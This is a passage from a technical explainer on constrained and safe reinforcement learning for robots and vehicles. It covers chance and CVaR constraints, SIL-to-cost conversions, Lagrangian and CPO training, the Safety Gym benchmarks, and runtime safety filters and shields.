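With δ at 0.001, the arm may move too fast near a person in at most one run in 1,000. A second version suits requirements with a budget, such as the 20 steps allowed in a danger zone. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) writes it as P( total cost ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ. The vehicle in the example above fails this constraint for any δ below 10%.

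Chance constraints are closer than expected-cost constraints to what a safety engineer means, but they are harder to work with. If the transition probabilities are known, an expected-cost problem reduces to a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. A chance-constrained problem generally doesn't, because the constraint depends on whole trajectories and not on a sum of separate averages. Lu and Yi prove that chance constraints don't necessarily increase the data needed for learning. Their result applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that a planner can already solve the resulting optimisation problem.

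Rare violations also make estimates less precise. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that when a share p of runs contains a violation, the relative variance of an estimate from N runs grows like 1/(pN). If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, a batch of 10,000 runs includes about ten such runs, and the typical error is roughly 30% of the value being estimated.

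The effect appeared in their experiments, where an established algorithm that estimated the constraint directly from violations settled at violation rates of 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% in three simulated environments, against a permitted 2%. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot and a small drone and found that the pure chance form tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse.

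A chance constraint can also create an unintended incentive to be no safer than required. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example in which a system must end up safe with a probability of at least 25%. One action adds nothing to the objective being minimized and always ends unsafely. The other adds 1 and ends safely half the time. The policy that minimizes the objective while meeting the requirement picks each action half the time, so it is safe on exactly 25% of runs, although always choosing the second action would make it safe on 50%.

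In a simulation by Schmid and colleagues, a delivery robot has to reach its target safely with a probability of 0.6. The standard controller occasionally abandons a delivery to save energy. In an aircraft controller built this way, fuel saved by a crash would count as a gain. Schmid and colleagues therefore exclude unsafe runs from the quantity to be minimised, which reduces the average effort of a successful delivery from 21.8 units to 19.7.

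Engineers use a tolerable failure rate to limit the failures they could not remove. When that rate is written as a constraint in an optimisation problem, it becomes an allowance, and the best-scoring policy will use all of it whenever failing earns more reward than succeeding. Ending the run at the first violation removes this incentive only if the agent would have gained reward by continuing. If each remaining step would have brought a penalty for energy use, the agent could score higher by crashing early.

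### Limits on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For a quantity X where high values are bad,

CVaR_α(X) = min over η of { η + E[ max(X − η, 0) ] / α }

The best choice of η is the threshold where the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it. For the delivery vehicle with α at 0.1, η = 6 gives 6 + (0.1 × 94)/0.1 = 100. The policy that passed on its mean of 15.4 therefore fails a limit of 20 on this quantity.

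Let M be the robot arm's highest speed near a person during a run. The constraint CVaR₀.₁(M) ≤ 250 mm/s requires M to average no more than 250 mm/s over the worst tenth of runs.

Unlike a chance constraint, a CVaR constraint accounts for how severe violations are. Suppose two arms each exceed the speed limit on 5% of runs and peak at 200 mm/s on the rest. The first reaches 260 mm/s on those 5% of runs, and the second reaches 2,000 mm/s. Both satisfy a chance constraint with δ = 10%. The average peak speed over the worst 10% of runs is 230 mm/s for the first arm and 1,100 mm/s for the second, so only the first satisfies the CVaR constraint, although it still breaks the original rule on 5% of runs.

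Readers of a CVaR requirement have to check which convention it follows. Tetteh and Fleming write 0.1 for the worst 10% of runs. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) instead defines α as the share of runs left out, so 0.9 means the worst 10%. Confusing the two would replace an average over the worst 10% of runs with one over the worst 90%.

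### Limits on every step

The word "never" in the original rule corresponds most directly to a constraint on each step:

P( cₜ = 0 ) = 1 for every step t

Wachi and colleagues call this an almost-sure constraint, because any exceptions have a total probability of zero. The limit can change from step to step, as a road's speed limit does during a drive. A much weaker version limits only the average cost at each step. If 1% of runs may violate the limit at any given step, every run could contain a violation over 100 steps.

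A budget for a whole mission can also be written as a limit on each step if the remaining budget is tracked. Wachi and colleagues do this by requiring that the next step never use more than what is left. Once the budget is used up, the vehicle must stay out of the danger zone. The policy needs the remaining budget as an input, and the vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained did not have it.

Writing a stricter constraint doesn't ensure that a policy can meet it. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter families of constraint on a navigation task with many hazards, including one that gave the policy its remaining cost budget as an input. As they tightened the constraints, return collapsed towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had safety costs above about 130, against a limit of 25. The same kind of tightening worked on two simulated walking and running tasks, where safe episodes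 were common and still earned high rewards.

The speed rule may be impossible to satisfy at every step. If a person walks within two metres of an arm already moving at 1 m/s, the arm immediately breaks the rule, whatever the policy does next. An almost-sure constraint therefore forces the arm to stay slow whenever somebody might appear. The requirement could instead allow the arm time to brake, but this requires a way to write deadlines.

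### Temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logical formulas with words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The original speed rule becomes

always( person near → speed ≤ 250 mm/s )

where the arrow means "implies". At ten steps a second, a version that gives the arm half a second to slow down is

always( person near for the last 5 steps → speed ≤ 250 mm/s )

The rule for the rotating blade under its cover, with its one-second deadline, has the same structure. The sums in the earlier forms can express such a deadline only if the state includes a timer. With a timer, developers can again give each missed deadline a cost of 1.

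Berducci and Grosu use a small language of this kind, in which "ensure" requires a condition to hold at every step, "achieve" requires it to hold at least once, and "conquer" requires it to become true and stay true. Each formula is either true or false for a given run, so developers have to add a probability to specify how often the policy must satisfy it. The first speed formula is identical to the step-wise constraint if this probability is 1, and to the chance constraint if it is 1 − δ.

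Writing a rule in logic also doesn't enforce it. *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) gives a formula that closely resembles the speed rule: the agent must either keep a minimum distance from an object or stay below a speed limit. The method predicts the next state and adds 1 to the reward if the prediction satisfies the formula. In simulated tasks, the agent reached 95% constraint satisfaction, against 83% for two standard methods that train with a cost limit. This is an improvement, but the reward only encourages the agent to satisfy the formula, and the agent still violates it some of the time.

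### Which forms imply which

The table shows what each constraint implies for the arm if its policy truly satisfies that constraint. Steps in the run are numbered from 0 to T.

| Constraint that holds | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| No violation at any step, with probability 1 | Every other form, at any limit | |
| Peak speeds in the worst 10% of runs average at most 250 mm/s | At most 10% of runs contain a violation | No run contains a violation |
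| At most a share δ of runs contains a violation | The expected number of violating steps is at most δ × (T + 1) | Violations are brief or slight |
| The expected number of violating steps, undiscounted, is at most δ | At most a share δ of runs contains a violation | No run contains many violating steps |
| The expected discounted number of violating steps is at most d | At most a share d/γᵀ of runs contains a violation | At most a share d of runs contains a violation |

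The fourth row is the case in which an ordinary expected-cost constraint does bound the chance of harm. The cost has to count dangerous events, without a discount. The proof is short, and Wachi and colleagues trace it to earlier work on planning for space robots. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, and that sum is the expected number of violations:

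P( at least one violation ) ≤ P( c₀ = 1 ) + P( c₁ = 1 ) + … = E[ number of violations ]

This bound is close to the true probability when violations are rare and isolated, but loose when they come in clusters. If one run in 1,000 contains a breach that lasts 100 steps, the expected number of violating steps is 0.1, a hundred times the chance of a breach. A limit on the expected step count would then be a hundred times stricter than necessary. Developers can avoid this by counting each breach once or by ending the run at the first one. If the run ends at the first breach, the undiscounted expected cost exactly equals the probability of a violation.

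Discounting weakens the guarantee because late violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues calculate by how much, when developers set the discounted limit to correspond to a violation probability of δ. For episodes of 500 steps, the length they used for the humanoid, a discount factor of 0.99 would loosen the guarantee about thirtyfold in the worst case, where every violation comes at the very end. A target of 1% would then guarantee only a violation probability below 30%. They discounted anyway because it gave better results in practice.

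The guarantees in such papers often contain another probability that is easy to mistake for δ. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two. Its theorem guarantees, with high probability over the randomness of learning, an expected cost below the limit, but not a safe outcome on each run. A statement that a policy is "safe with 99% probability" can therefore mean that training succeeds 99 times in 100, with no particular limit on how often the resulting policy causes harm.

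### From a SIL to a cost limit

Suppose now that the policy performs the speed-limiting function itself, and that the risk assessment calls for SIL 2 in continuous operation. That allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps, so the allowance per step is

10⁻⁷ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹

With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … add up to 100, so the discounted sum has an effective horizon of about 100 steps, or ten seconds. If each dangerous failure has a cost of 1, the cost limit d is 100 times the allowance per step, which makes d roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻⁹.

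The cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium is 25 per 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step, which is nearly a billion times the upper end of the SIL 2 allowance. The two limits measure different things, since a costly step in the benchmark may mean only that a simulated robot has entered a marked zone. But algorithms tuned to keep a count near 25 have not been shown to work with a limit of 10⁻⁹.

The conversion also assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout a shift. The constraint is a discounted sum that starts at the beginning of a run, so a failure one minute in has only 0.24% of the weight of an immediate one. The policy could therefore satisfy the limit and still become dangerous later in the shift. Gu and colleagues also list a limit on the average cost per step over the whole run, which fits an hourly rate better. Here that limit would be 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

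A safety function that acts only on demand is easier to express as a constraint. SIL 2 allows it to fail on between 0.1% and 1% of demands. Developers can start every run with a demand and impose a chance constraint with δ in that range, without discounting or converting to steps.

The main obstacle for continuous operation is that the dangerous failures that the constraint is meant to limit would almost never occur in training. A batch of a million steps covers about 28 hours. At the highest failure rate SIL 2 allows, only one such batch in 36,000 would contain a dangerous failure. Even a policy that failed a thousand times as often would have an estimated cost of zero in most batches, and those batches would give the training algorithm no signal to correct it.

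Extrapolating the chance of a violation from the ordinary spread of costs is unsafe. Tangri and Calliess compared the measured violation rates of their trained policies with the rates predicted by a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. In one environment the prediction was too low by a factor of about two million. Cantelli's inequality avoids such errors because it holds for every distribution, but it is very demanding. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the limit must be a thousand standard deviations above the mean to guarantee that the chance of exceeding it is at most one in a million.

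Developers can instead limit an event that comes before harm and happens often enough to measure, such as a close approach. The robot navigation paper mentioned above does this with two distance thresholds, so that the agent gets a signal before any collision. But a cost limit on close approaches no longer follows from the SIL, and someone has to show how often a close approach leads to an accident.

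### What the constraints leave out

All these forms assume that the state is correct. If the sensor misses a person standing beside the arm, a cost computed from the sensor's output is 0 and the run counts as safe. A simulator can compute the cost from the person's true position while the policy receives a noisy reading. The accuracy of the resulting probability then depends on how well the simulator models the sensor's errors, including rare ones caused by a dirty lens or a pallet hiding a person.

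The transition probabilities describe how the arm responds to commands. Unless developers also include hardware faults such as worn brakes, stuck relays and failed power supplies, the expected cost is averaged only over cases in which the hardware works. IEC's functional safety requirement covers the whole chain from sensor to brake, so a constraint on the policy covers only one part of it.

Even a step-wise constraint limits the arm's speed only at decision times. An arm that accelerates at 5 m/s² gains 500 mm/s in a tenth of a second, twice the permitted speed, so it could exceed the limit and return below it between two checks. Engineers can shorten the interval or add a margin below the limit, but the formula does not determine the size of either.

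Besides a low failure rate, a SIL requires a reviewed specification, a traceable design and independent testing, and no value of the cost limit d can replace these. Errors in a trained policy are systematic failures, to which IEC 61508 assigns no probability, so a cost limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ applies a number meant for ageing components to design mistakes.

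## How an agent is trained under constraints

Training adjusts a network's weights to raise a score. A constraint can therefore influence the policy either by changing the score, as penalties and Lagrangian methods do, or by restricting how the weights can change, as Constrained Policy Optimization does. All of these methods let the agent break the constraint while it learns, and in benchmark tests many of the trained policies still break it.

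### A fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

r′ = r − λc

Here c is the cost and λ is a fixed weight. Imrie and colleagues trained their delivery vehicle this way.

The weight λ sets how much task reward offsets one violating step. Suppose the robot arm receives a reward of 1 for each part it sorts, and moving too fast near people lets it sort one extra part for every 20 violating steps. Each violating step then adds an average of 0.05 to its task reward. Breaking the speed rule increases the arm's total reward if λ is 0.04 and reduces it if λ is 0.06. The threshold of 0.05 can't be derived from the rule alone, because it depends on the task and the arm's current skill. If the arm later learns to sort an extra part for every ten violating steps, the threshold rises to 0.1 and a weight of 0.06 no longer deters violations.

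A weight that is too high causes a different failure. Early in training, an agent breaks the rule almost whenever it moves, so a heavy penalty teaches it to stand still before it has learned to work safely. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) observed both failures in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, on a task where a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot violated the constraint heavily with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

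Suitable weights also vary a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a range of fixed weights on several simulated tasks. For each task, it selected the weight with the fewest violations among those that didn't clearly reduce the return. The selected weights were 0.3 for a task called DarkRoom, 1 for a robot that drives to a goal, and 10 for a four-legged robot.

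Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that designers cannot tell before training which weight corresponds to a given safety specification. They have to train a policy, measure its cost, change the weight and train again.

### The Lagrangian method

Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training, so the designer specifies the cost limit d and leaves λ to the algorithm. With J(π) for the expected reward of policy π and C(π) for its expected cost, the problem becomes

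max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

If the cost is above d, raising λ lowers this expression, so the minimisation pushes λ up. If the cost is below d, it pushes λ down towards zero. The algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps and records rewards and costs.
2. It estimates how much each action changed the later reward and the later cost.
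3. It moves the policy's weights towards actions for which the gain in reward exceeds λ times the gain in cost.
4. It updates the multiplier from the batch's average cost, with a learning rate η: λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d)).

The third step can use any standard policy update. Adding the multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO) gives PPO-Lagrangian, and adding it to trust region policy optimization (TRPO) gives TRPO-Lagrangian.

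A toy example shows how the multiplier λ behaves. In this example, the cost limit is 25 and the learning rate is 0.02. After each batch, the pursuit of reward raises the cost by 10, while the penalty lowers it by 10λ. A cost of 25 would hold steady if λ were exactly 1. Training starts with a cost of 45 and a λ of 0.8.

| Batch | Cost | Change in λ | New λ | Next cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 0.02 × 20.0 = +0.40 | 1.20 | 43.0 |
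| 2 | 43.0 | 0.02 × 18.0 = +0.36 | 1.56 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 37.4 | 0.02 × 12.4 = +0.25 | 1.81 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 0.02 × 4.3 = +0.09 | 1.89 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 0.02 × −4.6 = −0.09 | 1.80 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 0.02 × −12.6 = −0.25 | 1.55 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 0.02 × −18.1 = −0.36 | 1.19 | 5.0 |

The multiplier peaks just as the cost falls below the limit. At its peak it is nearly twice its steady value, so it keeps pushing the cost down long after the constraint is satisfied. By the time the multiplier has fallen back, the policy's cost is far below the limit, and training again mainly increases reward. The cost rises past 25 at batch 12 and returns to 45 at batch 15. In this example the cycle repeats forever. The average cost over a cycle is almost exactly 25, but seven of every 14 batches are over the limit.

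*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings in terms of control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and integral control by itself tends to overshoot. The paper's method adds a term for the present error and another for its trend. In the toy example, when 0.03 times the present error is added to the penalty, the cost falls only to 17 instead of 5, and after it next rises past the limit, it stays within about 2.5 of it.

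Better cost estimates alone would not remove the delay. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, even with perfect estimates, the multiplier that exactly solves the minimisation for a fixed policy stays at zero until the mean cost exceeds the limit, then jumps to its maximum. The penalty therefore begins only after a violation.

The method also replaces one hard choice with two easier ones that still need care: the starting multiplier and the learning rate. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the OmniSafe software library, a high value for either can leave the agent with little reward, while low values can let it violate the constraint. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that automatic updates are standard practice, but there is little evidence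 on their robustness.

Researchers are still working on the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Its tests are extensive but only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses methods that learn a separate multiplier for each state. These methods suit a rule that must hold everywhere, but they oscillate more, and the network that produces the multipliers can wrongly penalise safe places near a hazard.

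### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method guarantees a policy within the limit only once training has converged. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy within the limit too. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update, so it does not carry over an outdated value.

CPO has to predict the cost of a new policy using data only from the old one. The prediction is good if the two policies behave alike. CPO therefore looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d and whose distance from the old policy is at most δ. The distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

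Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the prediction can be. If the algorithm solves each update exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest difference in expected future cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy and then following the old policy, rather than following the old policy throughout.

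The bound is loose for long-horizon tasks. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, it allows an overshoot of about 1,400 × ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. Even an ε of 0.05 allows an overshoot of 70. Reducing the overshoot to 1 would require a δ about 4,900 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow.

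The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem by replacing the cost with a linear approximation and the distance with a quadratic one. It then shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the conditions. If no permitted step satisfies the cost limit, it ignores the reward for one update and only reduces the cost.

In simple simulated tasks, CPO kept the cost close to the limit. The Lagrangian method it was compared with often corrected too much or too little. On the circle task, the Lagrangian method's cost spiked around iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and could suddenly earn more reward by leaving the safe zone. Starting the Lagrange multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the tests with a simpler robot but could greatly reduce the reward.

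### What the benchmarks measure

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing such algorithms. Its three simulated robots are a point, a car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. They move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding marked zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes every episode, so the agent can't memorise a route.

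By default, the cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average total cost of 25 per episode. They compared algorithms over 18 tasks, scaling the results so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is the amount above the limit at the end of training, and "cost during training" is the average over the whole run.

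| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

This reversed the earlier ranking. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the return, while CPO kept most of the return but also much of the danger. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors on harder tasks, although they also left out a learned danger predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used. A cost limit is easy to satisfy when the robot accomplishes nothing, and PPO-Lagrangian's return with Doggo was zero to three decimal places.

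*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots, camera input and speed-limit tasks, and tested 16 algorithms with the same cost limit of 25. On six speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% but lost 45% of the reward. Navigation was harder, with PPO-Lagrangian exceeding the limit on six of 20 tasks and CPO on 12. On the five button-pressing tasks, PPO-Lagrangian kept at most 22% of the unconstrained reward.

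Some of the paper's conclusions are more favourable than its numbers. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm stayed within the limit on the speed tasks, but a humanoid trained with TRPO-Lagrangian had 2.38 times the permitted cost. They also credit a PID-Lagrangian method with fewer severe violations during training, yet its final cost exceeded the limit on 11 of the 20 navigation tasks. Damping the swings during training evidently doesn't guarantee that the final cost will be within the limit.

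The 2019 results from Ray and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, because faster simulators have made much longer training and more repetitions practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven constrained methods for 500 million steps per run, compared with 10 million for most of the 2019 runs. No method was best across the eight tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. They used ten random starting points (seeds) per result, after finding that uncertainty shrinks quickly up to five seeds. Ray and colleagues had used three, so small differences in the older rankings deserve little weight.

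Tetteh and Fleming found that giving the agent its remaining cost budget as an input did not help when there were many hazards, but it had worked well in an earlier test. In *Saute RL* (2022), an agent given this input drove a simulated car with an average cost of 0.22 during training, compared with 16.75 for CPO, and lost only about 3% of the task reward.

### Why 25 is not a failure rate

A limit of 25 violating steps per 1,000 permits one in every 40, or one every four seconds on average for a controller that makes ten decisions a second. This would be unacceptable if each violation could injure someone, but the benchmark's violations are much milder. Safety Gym's hazard zones are effectively circles painted on the ground, which a robot can drive through without touching anything. Brushing a vase for one step counts the same as striking it hard.

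The count also mixes frequency with duration. A robot that sits in a zone for 25 steps has the same total as one that hits 25 separate objects. Ray and colleagues combined all types of unsafe interaction into one cost, and they set no limit in their environments because they regard the limit as the designer's choice. The figure of 25 is an experimental setting rather than the result of a hazard analysis, and later researchers kept it to make their results comparable.

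Converting a benchmark score into a dangerous-failure rate requires knowing which simulated contacts correspond to a real failure of protection. The benchmarks do not include this information, so even a score of 1 would not indicate that a controller was close to SIL 1.

Gu and colleagues warn that setting the limit to zero or below can produce very poor reward.

### Learning by breaking the rule

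In the most common methods, an agent learns that an action is unsafe by taking it. Ray and colleagues concede that agents that learn directly from fresh experience must "continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". A run of 10 million steps that kept exactly to the limit of 25 violating steps per 1,000 would include 250,000 violating steps. At ten steps a second, the run would last less than 12 days and include nearly seven hours of violations.

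Simulation is the best way to avoid risk during training, and it removes almost all of it, but it moves that risk to the day the policy is installed on a real machine. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, list reasons why simulations differ from the real world, including wrong physical parameters, sensor errors, failing actuators and other road users who behave in new ways. People are especially hard to simulate. If the simulated workers never reach under the robot arm to pick up a dropped part, the policy is not trained to stop for one who does.

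Developers can also train a policy offline, on records from a machine that a conventional controller operates. This training adds no new danger, and the data reflect real physics. However, a well-protected machine produces few records of accidents and none of the actions that its controller rules out. The learned cost estimates are therefore least reliable for the unfamiliar actions that might make a new policy better or more dangerous.

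*SafeDreamer* (2023) combines a Lagrangian method with planning in a learned model of the environment, so the agent can predict the consequences of a dangerous action without performing it. The model still has to learn those consequences from data.

Cautious exploration tries to satisfy the constraint at every step, even during learning. Wachi and colleagues describe methods of this kind intended for planetary exploration and medical treatment. These methods typically start from behaviour known to be safe and extend it gradually, assuming that similar situations carry similar risks. That assumption works for a gradual hazard, such as a steepening slope, but less well for a sudden one, such as a worker stepping out from behind a pallet. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that methods with formal guarantees often rely on restrictive assumptions, such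 as an initial policy that already satisfies the constraint. Cautious exploration is realistic if engineers already have a safe controller, but the agent may never move far from that controller's behaviour. Developers can also put a safety filter between the agent and the machine during training.

### Events too rare to learn from

At the failure rates a SIL permits, nearly every batch of training data contains no dangerous failure. Even at much higher rates, many batches contain none. Suppose a policy fails on one run in 200, the limit is one in 1,000, and each batch has 100 runs. About 61% of batches will contain no failure, and after each of these the algorithm lowers the multiplier, even though the policy fails five times as often as the limit allows.

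Over many batches the errors in the multiplier average out, because a single failure raises it nine times as much as a batch without failures lowers it. The problem is worse for the policy update, because a batch without failures gives no indication of which actions to avoid, however large the multiplier is. When a failure occurs, the batch contains one bad run with perhaps hundreds of actions, and the algorithm has little basis for identifying which action caused the failure.

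Achiam and colleagues handle rare costs by training a second model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They add this probability to the cost, so the agent gets a signal before anything goes wrong. In their tests, the extra cost almost fully compensated for CPO's approximation errors. The second model also needs examples of unsafe states, so although it can spread the information from a few violations over many steps, it provides none about an accident that has never occurred.

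Rare-event sampling supplies the missing examples by making the simulator produce them more often. Suppose a pallet hides a worker from the sensor on one shift in 10,000. Developers can make this happen on one simulated shift in ten and give each such run a weight of 1/1,000 when they calculate the expected cost. Out of 10,000 runs, about 1,000 will now include the hidden worker. If the arm hits the worker in 50 of them, the estimated accident rate is

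50 × (1/1,000) / 10,000 = 0.000005

or one in 200,000 shifts. Ordinary sampling would need millions of runs to measure this as precisely.

This is the strongest available reply because it gives the policy a direct signal about an event it would otherwise almost never encounter. It works only for dangers that the developers have thought of and can simulate. The estimate also depends on the figure of one shift in 10,000, which has to come from the workplace. If workers are hidden ten times as often, the true accident rate is ten times the estimate, however many simulated shifts the developers run.

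### What the guarantees assume

The theorem for constrained policy optimisation (CPO) applies to an algorithm that solves each update exactly, but the working version solves an approximation from sampled data. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) restates the result to mean that the updated policy approximately satisfies the constraint if the current policy already satisfies it, which a randomly initialised policy often doesn't. Ray and colleagues' results show that the difference between the exact and approximate algorithms can matter a great deal.

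Lagrangian guarantees apply once training has converged, but real training stops when the computing budget runs out. In the toy example, the same algorithm and settings would yield a policy with a cost of 5 if training stopped at batch 8, and one with a cost of 45 if it stopped at batch 15.

Every method also depends on its estimates of future cost. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) examine a method that enforces the limit at every state by adding the estimated cost so far to the estimated cost still to come. They observe that these estimates are harder to learn for long tasks with several stages, and that errors can lead the agent to search regions where no acceptable policy exists. Underestimating the cost is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an unsafe policy then looks acceptable and the update will not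 correct the error.

Achiam and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin by training against a stricter constraint than the real one. If the real limit is 25, for example, developers might train with a limit of 15. The margin compensates for errors of a known size but sacrifices some reward. The theorem is too loose to determine how large the margin should be, so developers have to find it by experiment.

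Researchers can also freeze the trained policy and measure its cost on fresh episodes instead of relying on the guarantees. Most benchmark studies do this, and it requires no assumption about how well the optimisation worked. Tomilin and colleagues average 128 episodes for each final policy, which is reasonable for a cost that is usually near 25, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has only a 12% chance of appearing in a test of that size.

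## How a constraint is enforced while the system runs

Because tests can easily miss rare failures, engineers often add a safety filter, which checks each action the policy outputs and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the motors. A filter can be much simpler than the policy, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. In simulations, some filters have prevented every violation as long as their assumptions held. These assumptions concern the machine model, the sensors and the availability of a safe state, and a small error in any of them can cause an accident.

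### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a learned policy is driving a car at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 13 m ahead. The policy makes ten decisions a second. The brakes take 0.2 s to respond and then slow the car by 5 m/s². To stop, the car needs

0.2 × 10 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 m

For each proposed action, the filter calculates whether the car could still stop if it carried out that action for a tenth of a second and then braked fully. If the car holds its speed, it covers 1 m and has exactly the 12 m it needs to stop. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches 10.2 m/s and needs 12.44 m, but only 11.99 m remain. Any acceleration leaves too little room, so the filter blocks it. If the car holds its speed, it has 12 m left at the next decision, so the filter orders full braking whatever the policy proposes. The car stops just as it reaches the obstacle, so a real filter would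 add a margin.

The calculation uses only the distance, the speed and the braking figures. It would be the same for any policy, good or bad.

A machine can satisfy a safety constraint and still be unable to avoid violating it later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't brake in time. A filter therefore has to keep the machine within a smaller set of states, called the safe set, from which it can always avoid a violation. If the machine starts in this set and every permitted action keeps it there, it remains safe indefinitely.

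### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts filters by how they handle unsafe actions. All the filters rely on a check φ(s, a), which returns 1 if it can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject some safe actions but must never approve an unsafe one.

Suppose the policy can command any acceleration between −5 and +3 m/s², and outputs +2 when the car is 13 m from the obstacle. The safe range is −5 to 0.

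| Method | What it does | Command sent to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a fallback | Uses a prepared safe action, here full braking | −5 m/s² |
| Replacement by sampling | Picks a safe action at random | Anything from −5 to 0 m/s² |
| Projection | Picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one | 0 m/s² |
| Masking | Rescales the policy's whole range to fit the safe range | −0.6 m/s² |

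Masking is easiest to follow when there are only a few possible actions. The mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one:

π_safe(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / (sum of π(b | s) over all safe actions b)

If the policy would accelerate with a probability of 50%, hold speed with 30% and brake with 20%, masking acceleration raises the probability of holding speed to 60% and of braking to 40%. With a continuous range, rescaling also changes commands that were already safe. For example, braking at 1 m/s² becomes braking at 2.5 m/s².

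Masking requires computing the whole set of safe actions, which can take a long time. Replacing an unsafe action with a fallback requires only one safe action, so it may be the only practical method when the system must decide quickly. Projection changes the policy's chosen action least at each step, but it leaves the machine at the limit of safe operation. In the example, projection lets the car hold its speed, then has to apply full braking a tenth of a second later.

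### Shields built from temporal logic

Filters called shields often enforce rules written in temporal logic. For example, a rule might require a robot arm to move at 250 mm/s or less once a person has been near it for five steps. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple model that tracks how far a situation has progressed, in this case by counting the steps since the person came near. The software then combines this count with a simplified model of the arm to work out which speeds at each count still allow the arm to comply.

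Suppose the arm can slow by 250 mm/s per step, so it needs three steps to reach the limit from 1,000 mm/s. At a count of two, it can still comply by braking on every remaining step. If it is still moving at 1,000 mm/s at a count of three, it will break the rule at step five whatever it does, so the shield blocks every action that would put it in that state. The policy needs no memory of its own for this. A shield could similarly count the steps that Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle had spent in unsafe zones, which the vehicle's policy could not do.

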